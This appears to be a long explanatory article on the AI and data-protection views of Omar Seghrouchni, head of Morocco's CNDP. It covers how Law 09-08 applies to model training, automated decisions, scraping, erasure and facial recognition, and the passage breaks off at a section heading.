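# Omar Seghrouchni's public statements on artificial intelligence, generative AI and personal data

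## Who is Omar Seghrouchni, and with what authority does he speak about AI?

Omar Seghrouchni is a Moroccan engineer who has been president of the country's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de contrôle de la protection des données à caractère personnel (CNDP), since November 2018. The CNDP supervises how companies, ministries, associations and others in Morocco handle personal data. In interviews and speeches, Seghrouchni has argued that artificial intelligence (AI) that uses personal data already falls under Law 09-08, Morocco's data protection law of 2009. He also holds that people need a human to turn to when a machine makes a decision about them, and that protecting data helps innovation. His views carry weight because the CNDP can authorise, inspect and penalise the use of personal data, though it has no authority over AI systems that use none.

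### Career and mandates

Seghrouchni trained in automation, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. He graduated from Morocco's Mohammedia School of Engineers in 1986 and took a postgraduate diploma in mathematics and automation in Paris a year later, according to UEMF's *Omar Seghrouchni, President of the CNDP*, a Moroccan university's page on a lecture he gave. In 1988 he became a research engineer at INRIA, France's national computer science institute, and he later ran the real-time computing laboratory at ISEP, a Paris engineering school. Real-time systems, such as a car's brake controller, must respond within a fixed delay. From 1998 he held senior posts in consulting and in firms that design information systems, and led large digital projects for companies and public bodies in France and Morocco, according to MWC Kigali's *Omar Seghrouchni*, a conference biography. He also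 has two master's degrees, in diplomacy and in economic intelligence, according to NDPC's *Omar Seghrouchni*, a biography from Nigeria's data protection commission.

These biographies share whole sentences, so they are effectively one account, presumably from his own office. They list no research on machine learning, but they do explain his habit of treating data protection as a design problem. In *Perspectives stratégiques pour renforcer la protection et la conformité des données personnelles* (2025), an interview with the quarterly law and tax bulletin Lettre d’Artemis, he described data protection as first of all a matter of "functional architecture", meaning how the parts of a system fit together.

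Seghrouchni joined the CNDP as a member in August 2010, and King Mohammed VI made him its president on 17 November 2018. The King told him that day to strengthen the commission's means so that it could keep pace with technological and legal change, according to The North Africa Post's *King Mohammed VI Wants Better Control & Protection of Personal Data*. The King has since renewed his mandate. CNDP (2025) mentioned the renewal in a notice about new commissioners on 24 January 2025, and Seghrouchni told the Artemis interviewer, who thought it was recent, that it was more than a year old. Members serve five-year terms and can serve two, so if the same rule binds the president, his time ends around late 2028.

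He also chairs the Commission du droit d'accès à l'information (CDAI), which oversees Law 31-13 on the public's right to request documents from public bodies and hears complaints before they go to the administrative courts. Jumelages-Partenariats (2024) named him as chairman of both the CDAI and the CNDP, which protects personal data, in a report on a conference that the two commissions held for journalists in Rabat in April 2024. In TelQuel Impact's *Comment le Maroc veut bâtir sa confiance numérique* (2025), a supplement to the Moroccan weekly TelQuel, he explained that the CDAI has the same president, secretary general and staff as the CNDP, but nine commissioners of its own. They come from the administration, both houses of parliament, the national archives, the human rights council, the anti-corruption body, the ombudsman's office and an association.

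### What the CNDP is and what it can do

The King appoints all seven members of the CNDP, a president and six commissioners. He chooses the president directly, while the head of government and the presidents of the two houses of parliament each propose two commissioners. The commissioners named in January 2025 are Abdelaziz Amraoui and Majid Lahlou, proposed by the head of government; Zakaria Oulad and Fatima Saadi, proposed by the president of the House of Representatives; and Lahcen Madi and Mohamed Bouden, proposed by the president of the House of Councillors, the upper chamber.

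Seghrouchni describes the commission as independent of the state administration, business and civil society. No single minister picks its members, which gives that claim some support. But the commission is not completely separate from the administration. It inspects ministries, among other bodies, and TelQuel Impact's *La donnée, nouveau front de souveraineté* (2026) records that Lahlou is also inspector general of the agriculture ministry.

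The commission advises the government and parliament on draft laws and helps organisations to comply. It receives declarations of ordinary uses of personal data and decides on requests for prior authorisation where the law requires it. It records both in a public register, so anyone can check whether a given use has gone through the procedure and complain if it has not. Its agents can inspect premises and equipment. When they find a breach, the commission can impose administrative sanctions or send the file to the public prosecutor.

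In the Artemis interview, Seghrouchni said that the CNDP's penalties were not yet a deterrent and that the commission had put teaching before punishment. He promised more inspections and more referrals to prosecutors, and conceded that companies were right to complain about slow handling of their files. The CNDP grew from 14 people in 2018 to nearly 70 by early 2025, and these staff also have to serve the CDAI. He hoped for at least 200 in 2027, which he called enough to do "a minimum" in each area of work. In April 2026 he still counted the institution's budget and the status of its staff among his priorities. With so small a staff, the CNDP can explain how the law applies to AI far more easily than it can check the AI systems used in every bank, clinic and ministry.

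The ministry in charge of digital transition writes the government's strategy, and its agency, the Agence de développement du digital, carries out part of it. A separate directorate, the DGSSI, looks after the security of information systems. Seghrouchni said in December 2025 that these bodies execute while the CNDP controls. He therefore speaks about AI as a supervisor of data use, without the power to set national AI policy. He sometimes claims a wider role, as in April 2026, when he called the CNDP a "moral conscience" that goes beyond a policeman's job. Such statements, about society's values or the place of robots, carry the standing of his office but have no basis in any article of Law 09-08.

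### Law 09-08 in plain words

Parliament adopted Law 09-08 in December 2008, and the royal decree that brought it into force is dated 18 February 2009. The law firm CMS traces the principles in the law's first article to France's 1978 data protection law and compares the CNDP to the CNIL, the French authority. According to *Law 09-08*, a short note by the Moroccan strategic studies institute IRES, the law was meant not only to protect individuals against abuse but also to bring Morocco into line with its partners, above all in Europe.

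A shop's loyalty card shows how the law works. The customer's name, telephone number and list of purchases are personal data, because they identify a living person or make that person identifiable. Recording and storing the data, sorting customers by how much they spend and sending them offers by text message all count as processing, which covers any operation on personal data. The shop decides why and how this is done, so it is the data controller (in French, *responsable de traitement*) and has the legal duties. It must have a definite purpose, tell customers what that purpose is, collect no more than the purpose requires and notify the CNDP. It may not keep the list forever or use it for a purpose it never announced. It may send the list abroad only if the destination is on the CNDP's list of approved countries or a specific exception applies, such as the customer's express consent.

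All of this applies whatever tool is used. A paper card index, a spreadsheet and a machine-learning model that predicts which customers will leave are all ways of processing the same data, and Seghrouchni bases his argument about AI on this point. The law also applies to controllers abroad who use means in Morocco to process personal data, with exceptions such as data merely in transit, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers.

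Law 09-08 is general and lacks detail on many particular uses, so the CNDP issues deliberations, formal decisions in which the commissioners state how the law applies to a kind of processing. A deliberation interprets the existing law and cannot replace it. This distinction matters for AI because in March 2025 the CNDP announced work towards a deliberation on AI while a reform of the law itself was also under discussion.

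### Roles abroad

Seghrouchni often speaks for Morocco among other regulators. In early 2025 he said that the CNDP was one of eight members of the executive committee of the Global Privacy Assembly, which he described as the largest worldwide grouping of data protection authorities. He said it also ran the permanent secretariat of the African network of authorities (NADPA-RAPDP) and held the presidency of the Islamic network. He used "we" for all three posts, which belong to the institution, although a photo caption in the December 2025 supplement credits the African secretariat to him personally. By his count, the CNDP had then run that secretariat for seven years, about as long as he had been its president.

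These networks exist to exchange experience and bring national rules closer together. They give him an audience and early knowledge of what other countries plan, but no extra legal power at home.

Seghrouchni named AI among the topics for discussion at the first Atlantic meeting between networks of authorities, which the CNDP hosted, according to the state news agency MAP. African, Ibero-American, European and Portuguese-speaking networks took part. AI is less visible elsewhere. IAPP's *Omar Seghrouchni*, a speaker page from an association of privacy professionals, lists talks in 2021 and 2023 whose titles concern regulation and Africa's new legal frameworks. *Mr Omar Seghrouchni*, a conference programme page, lists him in sessions on international cooperation in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 African authorities met to discuss data protection in finance, with panels on open banking and financial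 technology, and agreed a three-point action plan, according to CNDP (2026). The CNDP also works with individual countries, and announced a memorandum of understanding with Nigeria's authority in May 2026 (CNDP, 2026).

### The record of his statements

He explains his reasoning at some length in three printed interviews. The earliest and most searching, in the *Lettre d'Artemis*, dates from the first quarter of 2025 and has 22 questions, one of them on AI. The interviewer asked about weak enforcement, slow procedures, facial recognition in the street and special treatment for public bodies. Seghrouchni answered each point, sometimes with a question of his own.

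The other two appeared in TelQuel supplements. The December 2025 interview has nine questions and the April 2026 interview has eight, and again one question in each is about AI. In April he also gave quotes for a separate article on digital sovereignty, which mixes them with the writer's commentary.

A notice in the December issue states that TelQuel produced the supplement in partnership with the digital ministry and the CNDP, that the partners helped to build the content, and that the magazine's newsroom did not make it. It is reasonable to treat the April supplement as partner content too, because it is devoted to the CNDP, carries the same "TelQuel Impact" label, names the same project director, and shows a TelQuel web address containing the CNDP's name on its cover. It is less clear whether the CNDP paid for either, since the December notice mentions a partnership but gives no sum. An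 interview of this kind presumably prints what Seghrouchni wanted to say, so it is still good evidence of his views. It is weaker evidence that the CNDP does what he describes, because nobody in those pages presses him on results.

Seghrouchni gave his most recent speech on AI on 19 June 2026 in Merzouga, in south-east Morocco, at the closing of RallyIA Future Lab, a programme that the digital ministry ran for more than a thousand young people. *Omar Seghrouchni (CNDP) : «Pas de succès pour l’IA sans protection des données»* (Yao, 2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "no success for AI without data protection". It is a short news report on the website H24info, not a transcript.

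The CNDP's communiqué of 18 March 2025 on AI, *الذكاء الاصطناعي وحماية المعطيات ذات الطابع الشخصي* (2025), is an institutional document rather than a personal statement by Seghrouchni. Two unsigned articles in the April 2026 supplement list its principles differently. Five of the six commissioners also speak in that supplement, on farming, smart cities, elections, the press and associations, but they give their own opinions, not his.

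Omar Seghrouchni is easily confused with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, an AI researcher and former professor at Sorbonne University who became minister delegate for digital transition on 23 October 2024, according to UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*. He heads a body that supervises the government she belongs to. Both gave interviews in the December 2025 supplement, and both attended the Merzouga ceremony. TechAfrica News' report on the ceremony, *Morocco Concludes RallyIA Future Lab to Boost AI Innovation and Youth Skills* (2026), spelled both surnames "Al-Sagroshny". Both have also warned that Morocco could end up in a "digital shantytown", she in an opinion article of December 2025 and he in a quotation four months later.

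## How does he apply Morocco's 2009 data protection law to AI?

Seghrouchni argues that Law 09-08 already covers the use of AI on personal data, because the law governs the processing of personal data and using AI on that data is a form of processing. He concludes that the CNDP can act without waiting for a statute on AI.

In an early 2025 interview with Lettre d'Artemis, Seghrouchni warned that it would be harmful to treat AI operations on personal data as though they were not processing. In April 2026 he told TelQuel Impact that AI applied to personal data is "one kind of processing among others", so the law "naturally" applies.

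The text of the law supports him. Article 1's examples of processing include collecting, storing, combining and erasing data, and anyone who trains a model on customer files does several of these. In April 2026 Seghrouchni said that privacy protection also covers paper, sound, blood samples and DNA, not just digital data. European regulators reason in the same way about AI. *IA : professionnels, comment se mettre en conformité ?*, an advice page for businesses from the French regulator CNIL, starts from the premise that AI systems must respect the GDPR like any other processing of personal data.

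Seghrouchni claims only that Law 09-08 applies to AI, not that it is sufficient. In both interviews he added that the details need spelling out, and in the second he mentioned a deliberation in preparation and an overhaul of the law. Bennani, in *AI Legislative Guide*, a survey by law firms, reports that Morocco has no legislation specific to AI and that the CNDP regulates its use. The second claim is too broad, because the CNDP has authority only over personal data. According to North Africa Post's *Elections 2026* (2026), for example, the commission's guidance to political parties before the September 2026 elections relied on Law 09-08 for consent, purpose and retention periods. For the labelling of AI-generated content, it cited the Penal Code and the organic law on the House of Representatives.

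Seghrouchni also explains why an old law can govern new tools: "We do not regulate the technology but its use." This principle fits a deployed model better than one still in training, which nobody is using yet. The law still covers training, because training uses data. But a rule about what data developers may train a model on is also a rule about how they build it, so technology and use are harder to separate than he suggests.

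### The communiqué of 18 March 2025

The CNDP took the same position in a short communiqué in Arabic, stating that Law 09-08 governs AI processing whenever it uses personal data. It called for special attention to such processing to guarantee citizens a remedy, especially against automated decisions. This attention was to be based on principles including integrity, transparency, trust and readability. The CNDP had also begun work on a deliberation, with hearings to follow.

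Press accounts changed the list. Yabiladi's *Morocco's CNDP launches deliberation on AI and personal data protection*, written with the state news agency MAP, lists integrity, transparency, fairness and clarity. TelQuel Impact lists integrity, transparency, *loyauté* (honest dealing), readability and a fifth item, remedies. "Clarity" and "readability" are probably two translations of the same French word, *lisibilité*. Fairness and trust are harder to reconcile. Article 3 of the law requires fair processing, and an inspector can examine whether a bank dealt fairly with an applicant, whereas trust is something the bank hopes to earn. Most likely, a French version had *loyauté* and the Arabic one did not match it. Achtari24, a Moroccan news site, left the list out and closed with a remark about not obstructing innovation, which the communiqué does not mention.

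The communiqué cites no individual article of the law on how AI should work and does not mention training data. It promises remedies against automated decisions but does not require that a human provide them. Seghrouchni's interviews include both training data and the idea that a human should provide these remedies.

### The data that models learn from

In April 2026 Seghrouchni said that the CNDP was working on the sets of personal data, "or data sheets", used for training. He used the English phrase and seems to mean the data themselves, but in machine learning a datasheet is usually a document that accompanies a dataset and records who collected the data, from whom, and for what purpose. A rule on datasets would limit what data a developer may use. A rule on datasheets would require the developer to document the data, which would at least give the CNDP's inspectors a record to compare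 with the purpose the developer had declared.

Several articles of the law already bear on training:

- Article 3 holds the rules, familiar from the loyalty card, that a controller needs a definite purpose and may collect only the data it requires. The data must also be accurate.
- Article 4 requires the person's unambiguous consent, with exceptions. The controller can do without consent where the processing is necessary for a contract with that person, for a legal duty or for a legitimate interest that does not override the person's rights.
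- Article 12 requires the CNDP's prior authorisation before a controller reuses data for a different purpose, or processes certain kinds of data, such as national identity card numbers.
- Article 21 adds stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as health or political opinions.

Haounani (2025) suggested that Morocco adopt transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation from the GDPR. Article 3 of Morocco's law has contained the last two since 2009, but the law does not explain how they apply to AI. A developer cannot tell from Article 3 when training becomes a new purpose, or how much data is too much for a model that improves with more of it. Europe needed further guidance too. At the Irish data protection authority's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) issued an opinion on how the GDPR applies to developing and deploying AI models. Seghrouchni similarly plans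 to clarify an existing law by deliberation.

### How a decision is made, and who can review it

His other concern is how automated decisions are made, which he calls their "fabrication". He told the Lettre d'Artemis that AI makes this process more complex and that the CNDP must ensure it stays honest, fair, just and verifiable. Citizens, he said, must always have "a human and regulatory recourse when necessary".

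The word directs attention to the steps behind the result: the data, the model, the threshold for a refusal and the employee who signs it. Of his four adjectives, "verifiable" is the most demanding for the CNDP. A scoring model can combine hundreds of inputs in ways its own developers struggle to explain, and Seghrouchni conceded that the commission had to develop its skills to monitor compliance.

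Article 11 of Law 09-08 restricts automated decisions. A court may not base a judgment of someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates aspects of their personality. No one may make any other decision with legal effects based solely on automated processing that profiles the person or evaluates their personality. But a decision made while concluding or performing a contract does not count as solely automated if the person had a chance to present their observations.

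Seghrouchni's idea of human recourse goes further than Article 11, which does not require the person who reads the observations to have any power to change the outcome. The word "solely" also allows decisions in which an employee simply approves whatever the computer proposes. And the article covers only decisions with legal effects, whereas the GDPR also covers those that affect someone in a similarly significant way. In April 2026 Seghrouchni spoke of "maintaining" human recourse, as though the law already secured it, but the law does so only in part. His planned deliberation could therefore matter most here. It could state what a meaningful review involves, but it could not widen the scope that parliament gave Article 11.

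### An illustration: a refused loan

The following example, which is not Seghrouchni's, shows how the articles apply together. A Moroccan bank trains a credit-scoring model on the files of 200,000 past borrowers. The model learns which combinations of income, debts and account activity preceded a default. A client named Salma applies for a car loan and gets a low score, and the bank refuses her application.

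The bank's first duty arises before it trains the model. It collected the old files to manage those borrowers' accounts and loans, so if building a model is a different purpose, Article 12 requires the CNDP's authorisation. The files probably also contain identity card numbers, and processing those requires authorisation even if the bank argues that assessing risk was always part of lending. Under Article 4, the bank also needs either the past borrowers' consent or an exception. Their contracts do not depend on the model, so without consent it would have to rely on its legitimate interest in avoiding bad loans.

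Next, the bank chooses the training data, and Article 3 rules out information with no bearing on repayment. Card payments to a clinic may predict default, but they can also reveal an illness, so the conditions for sensitive data apply. Belkhadir and Kellati, two legal scholars at the university in El Jadida, argue that banks that want the benefits of AI must build in rigorous data protection. For this bank, that could mean deleting such payments before training.

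If a foreign company hosts the model, the bank needs a contract that binds the host to protect the data. Unless the host's country is on the CNDP's approved list, Articles 43 and 44 also require a specific ground for the transfer, such as an authorisation based on contractual safeguards.

When Salma applies, Article 5 requires the bank to tell her who is using her data, for what purpose and who will receive them. It does not need separate consent to score her, because Article 4 excuses steps taken at her request before a contract. Once the bank has refused her, she can make several requests:

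- Under Article 7 she can ask for her data in an intelligible form, their origin, and the logic behind the automated processing.
- Under Article 8 she can have errors corrected within ten days. If the file shows a debt that she repaid last year, this may be her most useful right.
- Under Article 9 she can object to the processing on legitimate grounds.
- Under Article 11 she can point out that the bank gave her no chance to comment, if that is the case.

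The bank can answer her last request by saying either that an employee made the final decision or that a refusal has no legal effects because it leaves her legal position unchanged. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the first kind of answer in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Moroccan courts need not follow that ruling.

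The law does not entitle Salma to the loan, or expressly to a new decision by a human. If the bank ignores her, she can complain to the CNDP. Article 53 sets a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 dirhams (less than €20,000) for refusing access, correction or objection. CNIL's *Décisions automatisées : sanction de près de 825 millions d’euros à l’encontre d’UBER* reports a penalty of nearly €825 million against Uber for automated decisions in Europe. Salma would also find little precedent to rely on, because as of November 2024 the CNDP did not publish its decisions against those who break the law, according to the legal research service DataGuidance.

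### Scraped data, foreign developers and erasure

The bank knows whose files it holds and what it wants to use them for. The law is harder to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their developers collect text from billions of web pages.

A prior declaration describes who processes which data about whom, and why. A developer who scrapes the web does not know whose data will turn up and can hardly name one purpose for a model that writes both poems and medical summaries. The law's definition of personal data has no exception for what people post publicly, so the developer still needs a legal ground under Article 4. The duty to inform also covers people whose data were not collected directly from them, although Article 6 lifts it where informing them proves impossible. The scraped data will almost certainly include sensitive data, for which the law requires prior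 authorisation.

Seghrouchni gave a partial answer when he told the Lettre d'Artemis that Morocco should eventually move to "accountability", under which controllers keep up-to-date registers of their processing and answer for them at an inspection. That would suit AI better than a form filed once, since developers retrain models and change their uses. But he said the country was not ready, because penalties did not yet deter, and put the change "months or years" away. In November 2026, *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era* (El Khyat, 2026) still described the update as something Morocco wanted. Registers would not settle whether scraping is lawful, a question he did not address in either interview.

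Article 2 of Law 09-08 covers developers abroad, and requires them to name a representative in Morocco, only if they use means of processing data there. A company that copies Moroccan websites from servers in California can argue that it uses none. The GDPR is broader and also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the European Union or monitor their behaviour there. Law 09-08 is therefore easier to apply to a Moroccan business that sends client files to a foreign chatbot than to the chatbot's developer.

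Seghrouchni acknowledged part of this gap in 2025, when he said that the reform should specify how Morocco deals with the digital giants and exchanges personal data internationally. In April 2026 he added that Morocco cannot take in data from a region with adequate protection and pass them to one without it. Under that rule, a Moroccan call centre could not paste European customers' complaints into a chatbot hosted in an unapproved country unless a recognised safeguard covered the transfer. He said that the CNDP took account of two European safeguards, standard contractual clauses and the binding rules that a multinational group adopts for its own transfers.

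The government seems less inclined than Seghrouchni to confront large technology companies. In November 2026, Ahmed Rahhou, minister for AI and digital transition, said Moroccan AI regulation would not involve negotiating with global companies or imposing obligations on them (Hespress, 2026). His remark concerned future AI rules and does not change Law 09-08. But if the government keeps to this position, Seghrouchni will have to rely on data protection law alone to get these companies to do what he wants.

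The right to erasure is even harder to apply. Article 8 lets people demand the deletion of data whose processing breaches the law, again within ten days. A technician can delete a person's row from a database, but a trained model has no such row. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters a little at a time, and traces of one person's data may be spread across many of them. Salma's bank could delete her file and retrain its scoring model overnight, but retraining a large language model can take months and cost many millions of dollars. Its developer can block the chatbot from giving out a name, but that leaves the parameters unchanged. Techniques for making a model "unlearn" something are cheaper than retraining, though it is hard for outsiders to check that they worked.

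Law 09-08 applies to a model after training only if the model still contains personal data. The EDPB concluded that nobody can assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that authorities must judge case by case how likely it is that someone could extract the data. It also accepted that an authority may order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. Seghrouchni took no position on either point in his interviews of 2025 and April 2026, and the CNDP's communiqué does not mention erasure.

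## What risks does he see in AI, and how does he answer the charge that rules slow innovation?

Seghrouchni worries more about how a country adopts AI models than about what the models might do. He warns of badly planned systems, sellers who ignore moral values, and a state that loses its say over how data are used. When people complain that rules slow innovation, he usually compares data protection to the highway code, which does not stop anyone from driving. The comparison addresses the claim that data protection and innovation are incompatible, but not the complaints of companies that wait too long for permits, and he has admitted that those companies have a point.

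### The digital shantytown and the pull of sales

In April 2026 Seghrouchni warned in TelQuel Impact of the risk of "living in a digital shantytown", where organisations add applications without an overall plan and the applications do not fit together. He thinks the resulting disorder would harm the way people live together. His remedy is to choose the right architecture and "urbanise" digital society. French IT consultants, among whom he spent much of his career, use *urbanisation* to mean reorganising an institution's systems as a planner would a city, with districts, shared services and rules for connecting them.

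He had named some of the shared parts a year earlier in the Lettre d'Artemis, where he called for a sound legal basis for the "bricks" of the new world, such as a national service for proving one's identity and a common patient record. If every clinic, pharmacy and insurer instead bought its own AI assistant, each would hold a copy of the patient's history with its own errors, and the patient would not know whom to ask for a correction. A common record would reduce the number of copies, but a single breach would then expose far more, a trade-off Seghrouchni did not discuss.

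His second warning, made in April 2026, was that people should not let "commercial logic alone" influence them and should consider the moral values that society wants to strengthen. He said some sellers forget those values and called for a fine sense of compromise, like balancing diet, exercise and comfort. He named no company or AI product. His examples were unwanted calls and text messages, which were a problem long before AI. He did not explain who decides society's values when Moroccans disagree about them.

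In his three printed interviews, Seghrouchni does not discuss such familiar AI risks as deepfakes, chatbots that invent facts about real people, job losses, AI-assisted hacking or the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. He wants automated decisions to be "just" but does not mention models that treat women or minorities worse. Some of these subjects lie outside data protection law, but others fall within it. The law's requirement that data be accurate applies when a chatbot invents a criminal record for a named person, and a deepfake uses an identifiable person's face or voice.

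### Sovereignty as control over use

Seghrouchni opposes keeping data inside national borders as a general rule, though many governments do so in pursuit of digital sovereignty. He told TelQuel Impact in December 2025 that protecting data does not mean keeping them "in your pocket" or in a safe, except when they are very sensitive. In his view, other data should circulate if legal protection follows them and the cybersecurity law (Law 05-20) and the DGSSI allow it. According to Chambers, Law 05-20 covers more than personal data and applies to public bodies and critical infrastructure, among others.

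In April 2026 he called his alternative a "sovereignty of governance". He said countries should think about borders of influence as well as borders on land. A Moroccan hospital could store its scans in Spain and still satisfy this idea, as long as Moroccan rules limited what the host could do with them and someone could enforce those rules. A data centre in Casablanca might satisfy it less well if an American company ran it, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it. He is right that location alone does not give a country control over its data.

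Location still helps with enforcement, because inspectors can visit a building in Casablanca but need foreign cooperation to examine one in Virginia. The digital ministry puts more weight on location. In the same December supplement, the minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, described a sovereign cloud, local hosting of critical data and a planned 500-megawatt data centre project in Dakhla. The two approaches can coexist, since Omar Seghrouchni accepts a safe for the most sensitive data. The minister's successor, Ahmed Rahhou, plans AI rules that, according to Hespress, will place no obligations on global companies. Those rules are harder to reconcile with Omar Seghrouchni's approach, because a country can hardly govern how its data are used without placing obligations on the companies that use them.

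The April article also mentions, in the journalist's words, a danger of passively accepting norms designed elsewhere. Seghrouchni himself argued that Morocco need not follow a "linear model" of development like that of Walt Rostow, the American economist who in 1960 described growth as a series of stages that every country passes through. He said Morocco should "anticipate and adapt", and traced the idea to a working group of Moroccan engineers in the early 1980s.

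Even so, he does not oppose foreign rules. In early 2025 he said that Law 09-08 and the GDPR converge in spirit and that he wanted to bring them closer. In December he called compliance with international standards an obligation. He seems to want Morocco to have a say in how it adopts such standards, and he has not proposed a separate Moroccan standard for AI.

Also in April 2026, he described sovereignty as "neither more nor less" than respect for the "private life" of states. The comparison makes sense if privacy means control over information. A person who tells a doctor about an illness has not given up privacy, because the doctor is not allowed to pass the information on. Similarly, a state can share data abroad and remain sovereign if it keeps a say in what happens to the data.

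The analogy is imperfect because a state, unlike a private person, must answer to its citizens for what it does. Seghrouchni knows this well, since he also chairs the commission that oversees the public's right to official documents. Officials could easily misuse the idea of a state's "private life" to refuse requests for documents, though he has not used it that way.

### ChatGPT and a Moroccan language model

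On 22 July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Seghrouchni took part in a colloquium on AI ethics organised by Morocco's National Human Rights Council (CNDH). CNDH's *International Colloquium on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2022) summarises his remarks in two sentences, saying that he presented Morocco's vision for data protection and privacy in relation to AI and called for the protection of citizens in the digital ecosystem. The council's chairperson, Amina Bouayach, was more specific at the same session and mentioned discrimination against women and people with disabilities.

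He has said little or nothing in public about ChatGPT. None of the three interviews mentions it or any other generative tool, and French-language web and news searches found no comment by him. He may have spoken about such tools in Arabic. The CNDP's guidance to political parties before the September 2026 elections covered AI, alongside personal data and canvassing, according to Le Matin's *Élections 2026* (2026).

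The best evidence of his attitude to generative AI is therefore the memorandum of understanding that the CNDP and the digital ministry signed on 11 September 2025. They agreed to develop a national platform for "responsible AI" and a framework for further national platforms based on a large language model. The minister described the agreement in an opinion article in the December supplement. The tools, which include generative AI and chatbots, are meant for citizens, companies and public administrations, and should reflect Moroccan language and culture, national law and a "sovereign digital identity".

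The CNDP signed this, so it evidently accepts generative AI in Morocco and wants to influence its design, which fits Seghrouchni's interest in architecture. The minister wrote the article, so the details may not be his. She did not give a budget or launch date, or say who would train the model or on what data.

Training data could become the hardest part of the state's own project. A model that handles Moroccan Arabic well needs a great deal of text by Moroccans, many of them identifiable, so Law 09-08 would apply to the project as it does to a bank's. The minister also wrote that algorithms should be "completely explainable", which is a very high standard because nobody can yet fully explain why a large language model produces a particular answer.

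The agreement also gives the CNDP two roles that may conflict. It helps the ministry plan the platform, and it must later judge whether the platform complies with the law. Early advice can prevent expensive mistakes, but if someone complains about the chatbot, the CNDP will have to investigate a system it helped shape.

### Facial recognition in the street

The CNDP took its firmest position on an AI technology in 2019, less than a year after Seghrouchni became president. Its *Délibération n° D-194-2019 du 30/08/2019* (2019) imposed a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition from 2 September, and the commission stopped issuing authorisations for the technology. It wanted time to balance security, economic efficiency and local services against people's rights, and to define what organisations could use facial recognition for.

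On 26 March 2020, after hearing from some businesses, the commission extended the moratorium to 31 December 2020 (CNDP, *Délibération n° D-97-2020 du 26/03/2020*, 2020). The moratorium was never a complete ban, because experiments could continue case by case (CNDP, *Communiqué accompagnant la publication de la délibération n° D-97-2020 du 26/03/2020*, 2020).

The commission distinguished between uses of facial recognition and made an exception for one of them. In July 2020 it issued a deliberation on facial recognition for "proof of life", the check that a person who receives a pension or benefit is still alive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CNDP Deliberation No. D-126-EUS/2020*. This check compares one face with one stored image, usually with the person's knowledge, whereas a street camera can compare everyone who walks past with a whole database without most of them knowing.

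Street cameras became a public issue in 2025. Morocco planned to install 4,000 in Rabat by the end of that year, with facial recognition and number-plate reading, at a cost of $10.4 million, according to *Morocco to Deploy 4,000 Smart Cameras in Rabat by Year-End* (Njoya, 2025). The CNDP responded on 21 March with a statement, *Vidéosurveillance et protection des données à caractère personnel* (2025), in which it neither approved nor opposed the cameras. The commission observed that countries treat the question differently, depending on their laws, culture, technology and public-order needs. Zouiten (2025) reported that it would hold hearings with everyone involved to reach a single interpretation of Law 09-08.

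Seghrouchni told the Lettre d'Artemis, when asked how to win the public's trust, that citizens must have guarantees of privacy and that lawmakers must set out everyone's rights and duties. He did not mind whether the guarantees came from Law 09-08 under the CNDP, from a law on public order, or from a separate commission under the Interior Ministry. He expected the result to reassure citizens.

Seghrouchni is right to involve parliament. Article 2 of Law 09-08 excludes data processed for national defence and state security, so the CNDP could not regulate every police camera. But it matters a good deal which body applies the guarantees. The Interior Ministry is responsible for public order, so a commission under it would be checking the ministry's own work. Elsewhere, Seghrouchni presents independence from the administration as one of the CNDP's defining features. He also did not say that cameras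 should stay off until parliament had acted, which would have been the equivalent of the 2019 moratorium.

The CNDP has since addressed a narrower kind of surveillance, adopting in November 2025 a standard application form for cameras in health facilities (*Délibération n° D-942-2025*).

### The highway code

Seghrouchni has used cars to explain data protection in all three interviews. In early 2025 he asked whether the owner of a car capable of 450 km/h would drive past a school at 120 km/h. In December 2025 he used the example of a car that could reach 300 km/h, with limits of 60 in town and 20 outside a school, and no honking near a hospital. In April 2026 he asked whether it was possible to drive without running over pedestrians, and said he hoped so.

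The comparison illustrates two good points. Something can be both regulated and heavily used, since few people would drive if nobody kept to their side of the road. The strictness of rules can also depend on the danger, so a model that sorts spare parts need not face the same rules as one that sorts patients.

The car comparison is less convincing as support for his principle of regulating the use of a technology rather than the technology itself. Governments regulate cars as well as drivers. Manufacturers must prove that the brakes work before selling a car, and Seghrouchni himself listed sound mechanics and electronics among the things a driver needs. The comparison could equally support safety tests for AI models before release, which he has not called for in these interviews.

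The comparison also leaves out the work of getting permission. In December he likened a CNDP receipt or authorisation to a driving licence and registration papers. But drivers don't need a new licence for each journey, whereas a company that finds a new use for its data may have to apply again, because an authorisation covers a particular use. Drivers can also read the speed limit from a sign, while a start-up that must collect no more data than its purpose requires may need a lawyer to work out how much that is. The lawyer's fee is a heavier burden for a start-up than for a large bank, which can spread it over millions of customers.

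### Privacy by design and a world without protection

Privacy by design comes closer to answering the complaint about cost. The idea dates from Canada in the 1990s, and in April 2026 Seghrouchni used it to argue that openness and protection can advance together. A developer who decides at the start that a booking app does not need identity numbers avoids the cost of securing them and the work of removing them from a finished product. This works best for new systems. When a Moroccan company rents a language model from a foreign provider, most of the design decisions have already been made, and the company can only choose what data to give the model.

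Public bodies do not always apply the principle either. Zakaria Oulad, a CNDP commissioner, said in the April supplement that no smart-city tender required a data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks, before the equipment went into service. Builders who skip the assessment have to deal with any problems after the cameras and sensors are in place.

Seghrouchni also answers the charge by asking people to imagine a world without data protection. In December he described salespeople ringing every five minutes to offer pizza or espadrilles, and a chickpea seller wrapping his goods in old exam papers. In April he added cameras in restaurant toilets, public medical files and neighbours who can see each other's bank balances. He said anyone who wants all this can do without data protection, though their fellow citizens may object.

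He calls this reasoning from the absurd. It does show that almost everyone wants some protection, but not how much. A company that has waited months for an authorisation wants a faster answer, or a rule that lets it start work and show its records later, rather than the freedom to put cameras in toilets. Criminal law and banking secrecy would also prevent some of these abuses even without Law 09-08.

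### Does protection help business?

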